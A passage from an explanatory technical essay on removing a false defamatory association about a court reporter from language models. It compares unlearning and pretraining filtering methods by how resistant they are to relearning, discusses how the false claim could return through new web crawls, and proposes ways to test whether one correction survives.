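| Strict filter, which also removed related subjects | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
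| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

The baseline in the last column is the strict filter. The unlearned model needed a seventh as much training to relearn what had been removed, so RMU had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. Selective gradient masking did as well as strict filtering without discarding text on medicine and chemistry, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

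The method is hard to apply to Lindt's case because developers have to reserve the weights before training, and few know in advance which reporters a model's output will defame. It would also store everything in her reports, including the verdicts, in the reserved weights.

Relative resistance can also exceed 1. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of the documents in a web collection and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens from medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model.

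| Method, at about 1 billion weights | Tokens needed | Relative resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, starting at a factor of about 3 in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. General performance hardly declined, though performance on biology became somewhat worse. Every model still caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest one. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

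The filtered model here needed about 0.1 million tokens and the one in the Wikipedia experiment needed 92 million, but the models, texts and targets all differed, so each count means little outside its own experiment. RMU also looks better here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained without most medical documents, whereas Shilov and colleagues applied it to one that had learned biology.

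Very high resistance to relearning is desirable for dangerous knowledge, but not necessarily for information about Lindt. Removal is judged against a model that never saw the documents, and that model would have no particular difficulty learning about her. If a developer suppressed her trial reports throughout pretraining, the next model might have trouble learning true statements about her work as well as false ones about crimes.

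### New data with the old reports

Neither an edit nor unlearning carries over to a successor model trained from random weights. The developer cannot copy the edit directly into the successor, because Δ depends on the old model's matrices and on its key for Lindt's name. Unless the developer also corrects the data, the successor can learn the false association again.

Those data may well include the original reports, because a new crawl can collect them from the newspaper's online archive and from other sites that may have reprinted them. Developers therefore have to remove the reports or strip the bylines every time they prepare data for a new model. Filtering by the old web addresses would not be enough, since pages move and new copies appear.

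Researchers have measured what happens when a filter misses documents, though not for documents about one person. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models became much better at Spanish when even a small percentage of the Spanish stories remained. Selective gradient masking worked better, because unlabelled Spanish stories still mostly changed the reserved weights. In one run, a model trained this way learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

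A language is far broader than one association, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many of Lindt's reports would be enough. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, small gains from repeated exposures accumulated, which suggests that a few reports in each new crawl would have less effect than the whole archive. But if a developer removed the archive once and then forgot about it, later training would include all 400 reports again.

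News coverage of the error could create an additional source. If Lindt complained publicly, other newspapers might print headlines such as "Chatbot calls court reporter a murderer". Unlike her bylines, such coverage could put her name and the false claim in one sentence. Nobody appears to have measured how such coverage affects a later model, and there are reasons to expect either result:

- **It could make the error worse.** A model that ignored the word "not", as some did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, would associate Lindt with murder even more strongly.
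- **It could correct the error.** The articles would say that she is a reporter and explain the confusion, much like the synthetic documents in the belief experiments. Many outlets might cover the story in their own words, which would provide the variety that made those documents effective.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the wording and on how many of the original reports are in the same data. A developer could test this by inventing reporters and adding to the training data plain accusations against them, articles that report and deny the accusations, or articles that only describe the reporters' jobs.

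The false claim can also reach the web when people publish chatbot answers on forums and websites, and a later crawl may collect those answers. Filtering by the newspaper's address or by Lindt's byline would miss this text, but a search for her full name would find most of it.

### Testing the correction of one fact

The studies of edits concern single facts but report averages over many of them. If 37% of ROME's edits survive fine-tuning, that figure is only a rough estimate of the chance that Lindt's correction will survive, since a single correction either survives or doesn't. The estimate is also based mostly on invented facts, and a true correction like Lindt's might last longer.

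The relearning studies are even more remote from Lindt's case because they measure how well a model predicts text about a whole subject. A model could get much better at predicting trial reports without ever calling the reporter a criminal. For Lindt, the developer would have to measure the probability of the accusation itself, over many wordings of the question and several training runs.

Measuring relearning speed also requires a baseline. Pretraining a large model again without the 400 reports would provide one, but that is too expensive for one test. The developer could instead compare Lindt with another person in the training data, such as a sports reporter at the same newspaper who is mentioned on about as many pages. This would mean training copies of the corrected model on new trial reports, half with Lindt's byline and half with the sports reporter's. If the model began to link Lindt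 with the crimes much sooner than it linked the sports reporter with them, it would probably have kept a trace of the old association. The test should use several sports reporters, because the model may have learned more about one person in a pair than the other.

Training on text that mentions neither Lindt nor any crime gives clearer evidence. If the accusation comes back, as knowledge of a whole subject did after circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*, the model can't have learned it from the new text, so the association must have survived the correction. If the accusation doesn't come back, the developer has learned less, because training on other text might still restore it.
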